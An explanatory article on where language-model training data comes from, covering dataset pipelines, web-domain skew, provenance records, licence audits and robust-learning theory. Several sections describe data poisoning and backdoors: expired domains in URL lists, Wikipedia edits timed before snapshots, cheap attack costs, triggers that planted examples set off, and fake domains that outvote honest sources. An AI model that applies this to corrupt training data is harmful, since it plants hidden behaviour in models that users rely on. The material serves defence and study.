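# Where training data comes from, how far it can be trusted, and what that does to a model

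## What it means to trust training data

Training data is the set of examples an AI model learns from. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the examples are mostly text: web pages, scientific papers, computer code, conversations and, increasingly, the output of other models. Developers write very little of this data themselves. They get most of it from websites, organisations, people, existing datasets and other models, and to build a dependable model, they have to decide which of these sources to rely on, and for what.

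A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Software splits the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure checks which token did come next and shifts the parameters slightly so that this token would have had a higher probability. This lowers the sum of −log p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The sum does not include any measure of whether the text is true. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shifts the parameters in the same way as the correct sentence does, and what a model ends up stating depends a good deal on how often each version occurred and in what contexts. Developers first run this procedure on an enormous body of data (pretraining) and then on a smaller, chosen set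 (fine-tuning).

### From the web to a training set

Outsiders can learn a lot about the data behind some models and almost nothing about others. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes closed models, which people can use but not inspect; open-weight models, whose developers release the parameters but keep some or all of the data private; and open-source models, which come with their parameters, data and training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of language models built at the Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the fullest accounts of an open-source training set.

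The team began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that automatic crawlers have saved over many years. They took 104 of its snapshots, up to the end of 2024, and extracted the readable text from the code of each page, which gave 252.6 billion documents. They then used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites on a blocklist, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. About 38.8 billion documents remained.

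Two-thirds of those were exact copies of other documents. After deleting the copies, the team searched for near-copies, such as an article that appears on several websites under different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version of each. Finally, it cut long passages that recurred across the collection. That left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the starting number.

Automatic classifiers then assigned every web document one of 24 topics and one of 20 quality grades, making 480 bins. To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many tiny models on different blends, fitted equations that predict test results from the blend, and chose the blend with the best predicted results. They repeated documents in the top grades up to seven times and dropped the worst. Web pages made up 76% of the final mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 14%, program code 7%,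 and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

Later training stages use smaller, more deliberately assembled datasets. Olmo 3 had a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens. The team labeled about 58% of those tokens as synthetic, including question-and-answer pairs derived from Reddit posts. Fine-tuning then used worked solutions, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable results. Many developers also pay human annotators to write or rank answers at this stage.

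The steps for preparing training data are fairly standard, though their order can differ. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes extraction, cleaning, deduplication and model-based filtering for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, with synthetic text already among its main pretraining sources. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, in which removing exact duplicates early was enough to cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

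### Where the source drops out

Every web document starts out with an address but usually loses it in stages before a model learns from the document.

Extraction removes menus, headers and footers, which are much of what a person uses to recognise a newspaper or a hobbyist's blog, though the developer can keep the page's address in a separate field. Deduplication does more lasting damage. When the same text appears on forty sites, it keeps only one copy and discards the count. Under the Olmo 3 rule, that copy is the newest capture, which may be a repost rather than the original. Earlier work had found duplicate counts to be a weak sign of quality, and Ettinger and colleagues knowingly gave up that signal to get a clean pool.

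Olmo 3's training mix draws web pages from bins sorted by topic and quality grade, regardless of who published them. The quality classifier learned what good text looks like from collections of answered questions and chatbot conversations, so it gives high grades to pages that resemble helpful answers, which can include fluent pages that are false.

Reusing another project's dataset makes a document's origin harder to trace. The scientific preprints in Olmo 3 came from a collection called Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another collection, RedPajama. Text written by a model is harder still to trace, because the model was itself trained on other sources. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the origins of language-model data, describes this as a second layer of unknown sources.

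Training discards whatever information about a document's source remains. For Open-1B, a small open model, Donaghy and colleagues joined documents end to end with a separator between them and cut the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. Their software tracked whether the next document came from the web, code or mathematics collection, but the windows contained only text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a meme about Apple's Tim Cook ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") and a biography of him. A human reader weighs the two by where they appeared, but standard training presents them as equivalent samples. The finished parameters also contain no link back to the documents that shaped them.

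### A few domains and a very long tail

Web data is spread very unevenly over its sources. Gao and colleagues counted the web domains in DCLM, a widely used open corpus of filtered Common Crawl text. The most frequent 0.2% of domains supply 41.6% of the data, and the most frequent 2% supply 65.1%. Yet even the largest site, English Wikipedia, accounts for only 0.256% of documents, followed by the programming forum Stack Overflow, the *Guardian*, Urban Dictionary and a fan-fiction site. The top 0.2% must therefore contain at least hundreds of domains.

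Vetting the largest 2% of domains would cover about two-thirds of the corpus. The remaining domains are harder to vet because each contributes roughly a hundred documents or fewer, which is little evidence for estimating how often a site is right.

How concentrated a dataset looks also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. *RefinedGAW* (2026) is a collection from German academic websites. In its web-page portion, one host supplies 0.09% of the documents but 9.3% of the tokens, and 37 hosts supply half the tokens. The collection includes the web addresses, so users can cap or exclude a dominant host. In other cases, the developer creates the concentration. *Mimir* (2026) reports on a small model for which ten of 161 datasets provide 66.5% of the training tokens. One Danish dataset ranks second only because the developers repeated it four times.

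The skew is most extreme in small languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or, less often, Wikipedia sites.

### Provenance, quality and authenticity

Provenance is where a piece of data came from, who or what produced it, and what has happened to it since. A provenance record is a written or machine-readable account of this. *PROV-Overview* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, describes provenance as information that people can use to assess quality, reliability or trustworthiness. A complete record may therefore give them reason to reject a file. An earlier W3C group had warned that the term is too broad for one universal definition. The group's working definition, which the digital records research project InterPARES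 Trust includes in its terminology, describes provenance as a foundation for assessing authenticity, so the two are distinct.

Data is authentic if it is what it is presented as, comes from the stated author and has no undisclosed changes. Data quality is how correct, complete and usable the content is. Source reliability is how often a source supplies data that is correct and fit for the task, regardless of why it sometimes fails to. Model reliability is how dependably a trained system is accurate, stays accurate on unfamiliar data, states facts correctly and is free of hidden behaviour. Experiments, rather than these definitions, should determine whether reliable sources produce reliable models.

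A respected source can be out of date. Olmo 3's training data includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 and web pages from as late as December 2024. If a country changed its prime minister in between, the Wikipedia article would have the wrong name for 2024, even though it is authentic, its provenance is complete and its editors made no mistake. The same copy is still reliable on the periodic table. Reliability therefore depends on the date of the copy and the task it is used for, which a single score for "Wikipedia" would hide.

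An unreliable source can still contain good data. For example, a post on an anonymous forum may give the correct dose of a drug even though half the forum's medical advice is wrong. The forum remains unreliable, because one correct post barely changes how often its advice is right. Unless a developer can check posts individually, keeping the correct one means keeping the bad advice too.

A file can be authentic and still contain false information. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. It therefore shows which key signed the file and that the file has not changed since, but the signer may have lied or made an honest mistake. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, states that content credentials, which are signed notes on a file's origin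 and edits, do not on their own show whether the content is true.

### Error, poor fit and manipulation

Accidental errors can spread into language models. Software used to scan two 1950s papers from *Bacteriological Reviews* joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next, producing "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. The older GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the nonsense term, but GPT-3 consistently did, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. The developers do not publish their training data in detail, so the researchers compared what is public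 and inferred that the term most likely came through Common Crawl.

The journal was respectable and the papers were real, so neither reputation nor a signature on the scan would have stopped the error. By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* treats it as a sign that paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, may have been involved. The error began as an accident but may have spread partly through fraud. The publisher Elsevier first told Retraction Watch that it was "content" with the wording, and later issued a correction.

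Data can be a poor fit for a model even when every statement in it is true. A faithful Bible translation can still be a bad basis for a model that should discuss bus timetables or vaccines in that language. NSA gives a more technical example, in which a supplier switches a measurement from miles to kilometres. The new figures are correct, but a model trained on miles will produce wrong results from them.

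Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data, by adding or changing it, to make the resulting model misbehave. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put new content at the old address, so people who use the list later download something its compilers never saw. The NSA puts the cost of controlling enough of a dataset to poison it effectively at roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in some. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes snapshots on a known schedule. An attacker who edits pages just before a snapshot can get changes into it before volunteers revert them. By one analysis, up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was open to this attack.

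The remedy for a data problem depends on its cause. An honest supplier can correct an error, and a developer can give an ill-fitting source less weight, but a manipulator will adapt to the next filter. These causes are hard to tell apart using only the data. The NSA suggests that a slow decline in a model's performance points to changes in the world, and an abrupt decline to an attack. This rule of thumb is not very reliable, because an attacker can work slowly and an unannounced change of units can cause an abrupt decline.

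### What poisoning research asks, and what it leaves open

Much of the security literature starts from the attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2025). This helps a developer decide whom to guard against and at what stage. Such a scheme doesn't cover the scanning error, because no attacker caused it.

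*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the main ways poisoned examples change a model. Wrong labels can lower performance overall, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact and produces bad behaviour only when a trigger appears, such as a particular word, sentence or writing style. Defences remove suspicious examples before training, limit their influence during training, or check the finished model for signs of tampering.

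One can also ask which sources are reliable, whatever the cause of any problems. This covers accidents, outdated copies and unsuitable text as well as attacks, and a developer can act on the answer before training. Developers can also ask it about groups of documents, which helps when a collection is far too large to read.

Reputation is a weak guide for the open web, though. The NSA tells developers to use authoritative sources where they can, but for crawled data it calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". It recommends consensus instead, for example accepting an image's caption only when the same image and caption appear together on many websites. But consensus can be wrong, because copies of a claim are not independent evidence for it. Twenty-two papers referred to a microscope technique that does not exist. Deduplication will also often have deleted the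 copies before anyone counts them.

Judging sources cannot replace the study of attacks, because a trusted site can change hands and attackers can fake the signs of trust. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on hidden behaviour in models, calls for methods to detect when supposedly authoritative sources have been hijacked. According to *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), an attacker can make a poisoned open dataset look more trustworthy and rank higher in searches. People then reuse and redistribute it, which makes it look more trustworthy still and hides the attacker further. The paper proposes five provenance checks to counter this.

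The share of sound data in a source is also the wrong measure of backdoor risk. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. A website with a million sound pages and a hundred poisoned ones is 99.99% reliable, and finding the poisoned pages requires inspecting individual examples and testing the trained model.

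## Why it helps to know which source each example came from: the theory

A source label records which source a training example came from, such as a web domain. Most training pipelines drop these labels early, but learning theory gives a reason to keep them. If an adversary controls a fixed share of a single mixed dataset, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a certain level, even if most of the data is good and however much of it there is. But an algorithm can get as close as it likes to the best achievable error if the data comes in groups labelled by source, most of the groups are untouched, and each group is large enough.

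These results belong to a framework called PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An algorithm receives random examples with their correct answers, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and has to pick one rule, called a hypothesis, from a fixed collection. The risk of a hypothesis is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. A collection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, will very probably pick a hypothesis whose risk is as close as desired to the lowest in the collection.

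### The floor for pooled data

In 1985 Valiant added errors to the framework. Each example now has a fixed probability α of being a fake chosen by an adversary, who has unlimited computing power and knows the right rule, the distribution of the data and the state of the algorithm. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) proves that for almost any collection of hypotheses, no algorithm can guarantee a risk below α/(1−α). So guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires that less than about 10% of the examples be bad.

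The proof constructs two situations in which the right rules differ but the data looks identical. In a simplified version, a fifth of the examples are fake, and one particular question makes up a quarter of the genuine ones. The two rules differ only on this question. Out of 1,000 examples, about 800 are genuine, and about 200 of those contain the question with its right answer. The adversary uses the other 200 or so to repeat the question with the wrong answer. The algorithm therefore receives about 200 examples that answer "yes" and 200 that answer "no", and it would receive the same data if the right answer were reversed. Whichever answer it chooses is wrong in one of the two situations, where it then fails on a quarter of all new examples. That quarter is the fake share of the data divided by the genuine share, 0.2/0.8.

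With a million examples, there would be 200,000 votes on each side. More data reduces errors caused by too small a sample, but here the sample already reflects the mixture accurately, and the mixture itself is misleading.

In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) studied a stronger adversary, one that sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace. No algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 2α in this setting. Because this adversary can remove genuine examples as well as add fakes, it can force a tie on a more common question. If 400 of 1,000 examples contain the question, changing the answer in 200 of them creates a tie, and the algorithm risks being wrong 40% of the time.

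These are worst cases, so a model trained on data that is 20% bad will not necessarily be wrong 25% of the time. That floor depends on all the bad examples supporting the same wrong answer to the same question. If the errors were random, right answers would still outnumber wrong ones by about four to one. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach arbitrarily high accuracy when answers are flipped at random with any probability below one half.

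Accidental errors are often not random, though. A misread column or an unannounced change of units causes the same mistake every time. Kearns and Li had faulty teachers and hardware failures in mind as well as malice, and the mathematics is the same whether the errors come from an attacker or a broken scanner.

Both floors also apply only to algorithms that commit to one answer for each question. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that an algorithm can do better by answering with probabilities. On a tied question, a coin flip is wrong half the time whichever answer is true, whereas a fixed answer could be wrong every time. Answering with probabilities halves the Kearns and Li floor, to 0.125 when a fifth of the data is corrupted, and lowers the other from 2α to 1.5α. These lower figures may be more appropriate for language models, which output probabilities, but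 they still never reach zero. Against the stronger adversary, Blanc lowers the floor further, to α, by using a separate set of examples that have no answers attached but are known to be clean, so this improvement also depends on knowing that some of the data is trustworthy.

### Learning from labelled groups

In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) studied learning when the algorithm knows which examples came from the same source. N sources each supply m examples, all drawn from the same distribution. An adversary who knows all the datasets, the distribution and the algorithm then changes the data of some sources however it likes. The adversary controls a share α of the sources and leaves the other k alone.

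The theory covers two kinds of adversary. A fixed-set adversary controls certain sources from the start, like a hacker who has broken into two of ten hospitals. A flexible-set adversary looks at everybody's data first and then picks which sources to rewrite. The flexible-set adversary is more dangerous because it can skew the data just by choosing which genuine datasets to destroy.

The algorithm has three steps:

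1. For each pair of sources, find the hypothesis whose error rate differs most between them. The size of that difference is the discrepancy between the two sources.
2. Trust a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is below a threshold.
3. Merge the data from the trusted sources and pick the hypothesis with the fewest errors on it.

Let s(m) be the largest gap that chance is likely to produce, across all the hypotheses at once, between a hypothesis's error rate on m examples and its true risk. This gap shrinks towards zero as m grows. Every honest source is within s(m) of the truth, so any two honest sources are within 2s(m) of each other. If the threshold is 2s(m) and most sources are honest, all the honest ones pass.

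A corrupted source can also pass the filter, but only if it is close to more sources than the adversary controls. At least one of those sources must be honest, so the corrupted source is within 2s(m) of an honest source and within 3s(m) of the truth, which makes its data nearly harmless.

The merged data consists of honest sources, which together are off by at most s(km), and at most a share α of corrupted ones, which are off by at most 3s(m). The total has to be doubled, because the data may flatter the hypothesis that the algorithm picks and also make the best one look worse than it is. The risk therefore exceeds the best achievable risk by at most

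2s(km) + 6α · max s(m),

where the maximum is over the sources. Both terms go to zero as m grows. The algorithm does not need to know α, and if nobody has corrupted anything, it learns about as fast as an ordinary algorithm would from all the data.

The same formula covers the flexible-set adversary, but s(km) then has to allow for every set of sources the adversary could spare. In the usual case, this replaces α in the rate of learning with its fourth root, which is much larger when α is small. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that the fourth root is a by-product of their proof.

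### A worked example

Suppose s(m) = 1/√m, leaving out the terms that depend on the desired confidence. With ten sources, two of them corrupted, and 100 examples per source, the bound is 2/√800 + 6 × 0.2/√100, or about 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.19. With 10,000 examples per source, it is 0.019. The Kearns and Li floor for pooled data with a fifth of the points corrupted is 0.25 at both sizes.

The table shows the bound for other arrangements, always with a fifth of the sources corrupted.

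| Sources | Examples per source | Total examples | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.191 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.019 |

For the same total amount of data, a few large sources give a much better guarantee than many small ones. With 100 examples per source, the bound never falls below 0.12, however many sources there are.

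Konstantinov and colleagues also conclude that honest parties gain from sharing data even if some of the others are malicious. This holds when α is fairly small. An honest party that used only its own 100 examples would have a bound of 2/√100 = 0.20. If it shared data with nine others, the bound would be 0.13 with one corrupted source among the ten, only slightly below 0.20 with two, and 0.26 with three. These are upper limits, and the actual errors could be much lower.

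### Why the labels matter, and why more sources may not help

Comparing 0.019 with 0.25 is not quite fair, because the two results assume different adversaries. The Kearns and Li adversary can corrupt examples anywhere in the dataset, while a fixed-set adversary can corrupt them only in certain sources. Perhaps learning from groups is easier only because the adversary is weaker.

Konstantinov and colleagues ruled this out with a second theorem. They kept the fixed-set adversary but had the algorithm merge all the sources before doing anything else. The adversary can then use the same trick as before, filling its sources with wrong answers to one fairly rare question until there are as many of them as there are right answers in the honest sources. For some distributions, the risk exceeds α/(8(1−α)) with probability greater than 1/20, however much data there is. This breaks the guarantee, which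 requires the chance of failure to become as small as one likes.

With a fifth of the sources corrupted, this floor is about 0.03. It is much lower than 0.25, partly because the proof uses loose constants, but it is the right figure to compare with the bound for labelled groups. In the worked example, that bound falls below 0.03 at about 3,700 examples per source. With smaller sources, the theory does not show that the labels help.

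The algorithm uses the labels only to determine which sources to trust, and its last step is ordinary training on merged data. A developer following this approach would need to keep source labels until the filtering was finished, and could then drop them. Olmo 3's web data, which is handled without regard to publisher, is closer to the merged case.

A third theorem gives a limit that holds for every algorithm, including those that use the labels. For some distributions, the risk again has a more than one in twenty chance of exceeding α/(8m). This limit does not depend on the number of sources, so adding sources cannot remove it.

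A rough example shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 sources with 100 examples each, 200 of the sources are corrupted, and a particular question comes up once in every 400 genuine examples. The honest sources contain the question about 200 times in total, and most don't contain it at all. Each corrupted source can include it once, with the wrong answer, and otherwise look normal. The result is another tie, and it would still be a tie with ten times as many sources. But if each source had 10,000 examples, every honest source would contain the question about 25 times, and the 800 honest sources would outvote the 200 corrupted ones.

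### How well this fits the web

Nobody could run this algorithm in its current form on a large language model. Measuring discrepancy would mean searching through every possible setting of the model's parameters, and Konstantinov and colleagues did not include computing time in their analysis. The gap s(m) also grows with the flexibility of the model, so for a very large network the bound would be too loose to be useful for a source of ordinary size. The theory is more useful as a reason to keep source labels than as a way to predict error rates.

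The bound also concerns average error, which a backdoor hardly changes. A source containing a backdoor could therefore pass the filter, and the final model could meet the bound with the backdoor in place.

#### Honest sources differ

The theorems assume that all honest sources draw on the same distribution, but on the web, honest sources can be as different as a medical journal and a fan-fiction site. The filter might reject an honest source for being unusual, and it becomes stricter as the number of examples per source grows. In the worked example, the threshold is 0.2 at 100 examples per source and 0.02 at 10,000, so an honest source whose true discrepancy from the rest was 0.05 would usually pass at the smaller size and fail at the larger.

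Several later results allow honest sources to differ, and in all of them the differences weaken what can be guaranteed. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) covers training where each source sends its own suggested changes to the model. Such training can in principle tolerate any corrupted share below one half if honest sources are alike, but if they differ, the limit falls to 1/(2+B²), where B describes how fast the differences between their suggestions grow. The limit is a third when B = 1 and a sixth when B = 2.

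Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, found that corrupted sources can cause error that more data does not remove. They estimate the parameters that work best on average across all sources, and the unavoidable error includes a term proportional to √α · h, where h measures how much the sources differ. The term is zero if no sources are corrupted (α = 0) or if the sources do not differ (h = 0). Otherwise, an adversary can pass off false data as the data of an unusual but honest source, and larger samples do not make the two easier to tell apart.

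The same paper identifies a weakness in filters that score each source and discard the worst, including the one Konstantinov and colleagues used. When a model has many parameters, honest sources scatter around the truth in all directions, so their deviations largely cancel out. An adversary can put its sources at the same distance from the truth but all on one side. Each source then gets an ordinary score, but together they shift the average away from the truth. In a simple statistical model with d parameters, this can make the error from corruption about √d times larger than it needs to be, or 100 times larger for 10,000 parameters.

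Tian and colleagues look for a direction in which the sources are more spread out than they should be, remove sources that lie far out in that direction, and repeat. In many cases, the resulting error is close to the lowest possible. But their proof assumes that the training loss is bowl-shaped near the solution, which is generally not true of large neural networks.

#### Most sources are tiny

The guarantee is weakest for the long tail of small domains that Gao and colleagues found in web data.

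Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, studied data that comes in many small groups, such as texts attributed to an author, some of them wrongly. For groups of m examples, they showed that enough groups can reduce the extra risk from corruption to about α√(log(1/α)/m). Even small groups help, but quadrupling the size of each group only halves that extra risk. For the related task of estimating a distribution, they also cite a lower limit on the error of η + α/(2√(2m)), however many groups there are, where η is how far honest groups may stray from the target.

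A developer could combine small domains into larger groups, but one bad domain can then spoil a whole group. If 5% of domains are bad and the developer combines them at random in groups of ten, about 40% of the groups will contain at least one bad domain. In groups of fourteen, the share rises to more than half, and the guarantee no longer applies. Combining domains that share an owner or publisher would reduce the problem, because fewer groups would mix good and bad domains.

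Large sources have a similar problem, because the theory counts a source as honest only if the adversary has not touched it at all. A site such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, would rarely qualify. A few bad edits may be too minor to matter, but a source that is 99% sound doesn't count as honest. Tian and colleagues mention recent work on estimating averages when some groups are wholly corrupted and others partly, which is closer to what happens on websites.

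#### Sources copy each other

The term 2s(km) assumes that the k honest sources supply independent examples. If all eight honest sources in the worked example republished the same 100 news agency stories, they would provide 100 independent examples instead of 800, and the bound would rise from 0.19 to 0.32.

Copied errors are worse. If one of ten sites publishes a false story and five others copy it, those six form a majority. The filter will treat them as reliable and may reject the four that got it right. Removing duplicates does not fully solve this, because the remaining copy may be labeled with a site that only reposted the story.

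#### One actor can own many domains

The theorems' guarantees depend on how many of the sources are honest, and web domains are cheap. If there are ten honest sites, an attacker can register eleven more and fill them with matching false data, so that most of the sites are false. The filter would then have no basis for favoring the honest ones.

Trusted data can remove the need for most sources to be honest. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) describes a case in which a very small amount of trusted data makes accurate estimation possible even though most of the remaining data is corrupt. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) weight sources by comparing them with a small trusted dataset, and do not assume that most sources are honest.

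Without trusted data, a developer has to count independent actors, so eleven domains with one owner should count as one source. The domain name alone does not show who owns it, so the developer would need to record who controls each site and where its text came from.

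## Tracing and recording where data came from

To count everything from one owner as one source, a developer has to know who the owner is, and most datasets do not come with that information. Developers usually have to reconstruct it by working backwards from the dataset they have:

1. Identify the exact dataset and version. Different datasets can have similar names, and one dataset can have copies on several sites.
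2. List the datasets it was built from, then the ones those were built from, until every branch ends at something other than a dataset, such as a website, a book, a group of hired annotators or a model.
3. At each of these end points, name the original publisher or author and find the date of the copy.
4. For every link in between, note how the data changed (filtering, translation, rewriting, labelling), who or what changed it, and which licence applied.

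Most new open fine-tuning datasets rework older ones, according to *OpenDataArena* (2025), so a dataset's ancestry can be long. Creators rephrase existing examples, merge several into one, keep only the best of many generated answers, or have a stronger model write new answers. They mostly don't document these links, so *Tracing the Roots* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to reconstruct which datasets came from which. The resulting network includes only 44 specialised science datasets, and these rely heavily on data from other fields. Datasets can also inherit errors from earlier ones. If an early dataset contains questions from a standard test, those questions can pass unnoticed into later datasets, and models trained on them will score higher on the test than their ability warrants.

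### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts, made the best-known attempt to do this work by hand. Its paper, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data containing 1,858 datasets in total.

For each dataset, they recorded its name, the paper describing it, the collection it belonged to, and links to its copies on hosting sites. They also noted its languages, tasks, topics, text lengths, format and date. The provenance fields covered licences, the original sources of the text, the institutions that created the dataset, and how often people had cited and downloaded it.

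Software collected links and download counts, and GPT-4 assigned topics from a sample of 100 examples per dataset. Most of the harder work was manual. Collections generally cite papers without listing the sources of the text, so volunteers went through about 500 papers to find them. Wikipedia was a source for about 15% of the datasets and Reddit for 6%. Another 7% used web pages that the datasets' creators had not identified, so the volunteers could not trace the text further. The recorded date is when the dataset came out, and the text may be much older.

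The annotators examined licences most closely. Licences are a good test of the records on hosting sites, because annotators can compare a site's label with what the creators wrote, though a licence has no bearing on whether a text is true. The annotators first gathered every licence that any site or paper gave for a dataset, then looked for one that the creators had applied to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required attribution, or required derived datasets to carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest.

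After this search, 31% of the datasets still had no known licence. The share was much higher on the three hosting sites in the table: GitHub, where programmers share code; Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets; and Papers with Code, which linked research papers to their code and data.

| Site | No licence given | Same category as the annotators | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
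| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The last column includes blank entries for datasets whose creators had restricted commercial use. Without the blanks, the sites differ much more. Of 432 restricted datasets, 122 were marked as open to commercial use on Hugging Face, 58 on GitHub and 7 on Papers with Code.

Existing licence labels were unreliable. Hugging Face had labels for 569 of the datasets, but the annotators agreed with only 260 of them. For another 175, they could not find any licence from the creators. Mahari and colleagues think contributors usually made an honest mistake, seeing a licence on a project's code and assuming it covered the data.

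Some of the disagreement depends on the annotators' decision to count OpenAI's terms of use as a ban on commercial use. The terms forbid using the output of OpenAI's models to build competing models. They made up 12.3% of all the licences the annotators recorded, and it is disputed whether they bind people who did not generate the output themselves. The annotators also took creators at their word, so a licence they recorded accurately is still worthless if the creator had no right to license the underlying text.

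### What has changed since

The Initiative's next audit, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), examined the websites that datasets came from. It sampled 14,000 web domains from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three text collections derived from Common Crawl. Annotators visited about 6,000 of these domains, including the largest in each collection, and recorded each site's purpose and whether it had paywalls, advertising, explicit material or content written mainly by users.

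The researchers also gathered monthly copies of each site's terms of service and its robots.txt file, where the owner lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three collections came from sites that completely blocked at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or web archive. By April 2024 the share had risen to 5–7%, and for the largest sites it had risen from under 3% to 20–33%. Among news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. A site's terms and its robots.txt file often contradicted each other.

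Permission to use a site therefore depends on the date, so a provenance record should include the crawl date and the rules in force then. Because of the restrictions, Longpre and colleagues expect crawlers that obey robots.txt to collect less from news sites and forums, and relatively more from online shops and organisations' websites.

The Initiative has since extended its audits to speech and video. It found that public datasets cover more languages than before, but the balance between languages and regions has not improved significantly since 2013.

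Licence labels have become more common. In the 2023 audit, 50–80% of the datasets from before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12% of those from 2023. But labelled datasets often lack the documents their licence requires. Popular permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 let people reuse a work if they pass on the licence text and a copyright notice, which names the rights holder. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,015 datasets with such labels and found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text. Only 2.3% had both the text and the notice, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub.

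A missing notice matters for provenance because the notice may be the only place where the rights holder's name appears. Even when a dataset had both documents, only 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Only 6% of applications kept the notice of a properly documented model. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that restrictive terms disappeared in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application because developers had put the application under a permissive licence.

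### A record for one paragraph

In 2013 the W3C published PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance records that software can read. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three basic concepts. An entity is a thing, such as a web page or a dataset. An activity, such as translation, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity.

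Suppose a Danish health agency publishes a paragraph on the dose of a vaccine. A lab crawls the page, filters the text, translates it into English and places it in a fine-tuning set. In PROV's text notation, without the file header, the record could look like this:

```
entity(ex:page)
entity(ex:danish)
entity(ex:kept)
entity(ex:english)
entity(ex:set1, [prov:type='prov:Collection'])
entity(ex:rules, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])
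agent(ex:agency, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
agent(ex:lab, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
agent(ex:mt2, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
activity(ex:crawl)
activity(ex:filter)
activity(ex:translate)
activity(ex:assemble)

wasAttributedTo(ex:page, ex:agency)

used(ex:crawl, ex:page, 2024-05-03T09:12:00)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:danish, ex:crawl, 2024-05-03T09:12:00)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:crawl, ex:lab, -)

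used(ex:filter, ex:danish, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:kept, ex:filter, 2024-06-10T14:00:00)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:filter, ex:lab, ex:rules)

used(ex:translate, ex:kept, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:english, ex:translate, 2024-06-12T08:30:00)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:translate, ex:mt2, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:mt2, ex:lab)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:english, ex:kept)

used(ex:assemble, ex:english, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:set1, ex:assemble, 2024-07-01T10:00:00)
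wasAssociatedWith(ex:assemble, ex:lab, -)
hadMember(ex:set1, ex:english)
```

The prefix "ex:" marks names invented for this example, and a dash stands for optional information the lab left out. The "plan" attached to the filtering step is the set of rules the lab's software followed. "ex:mt2" is the translation program.

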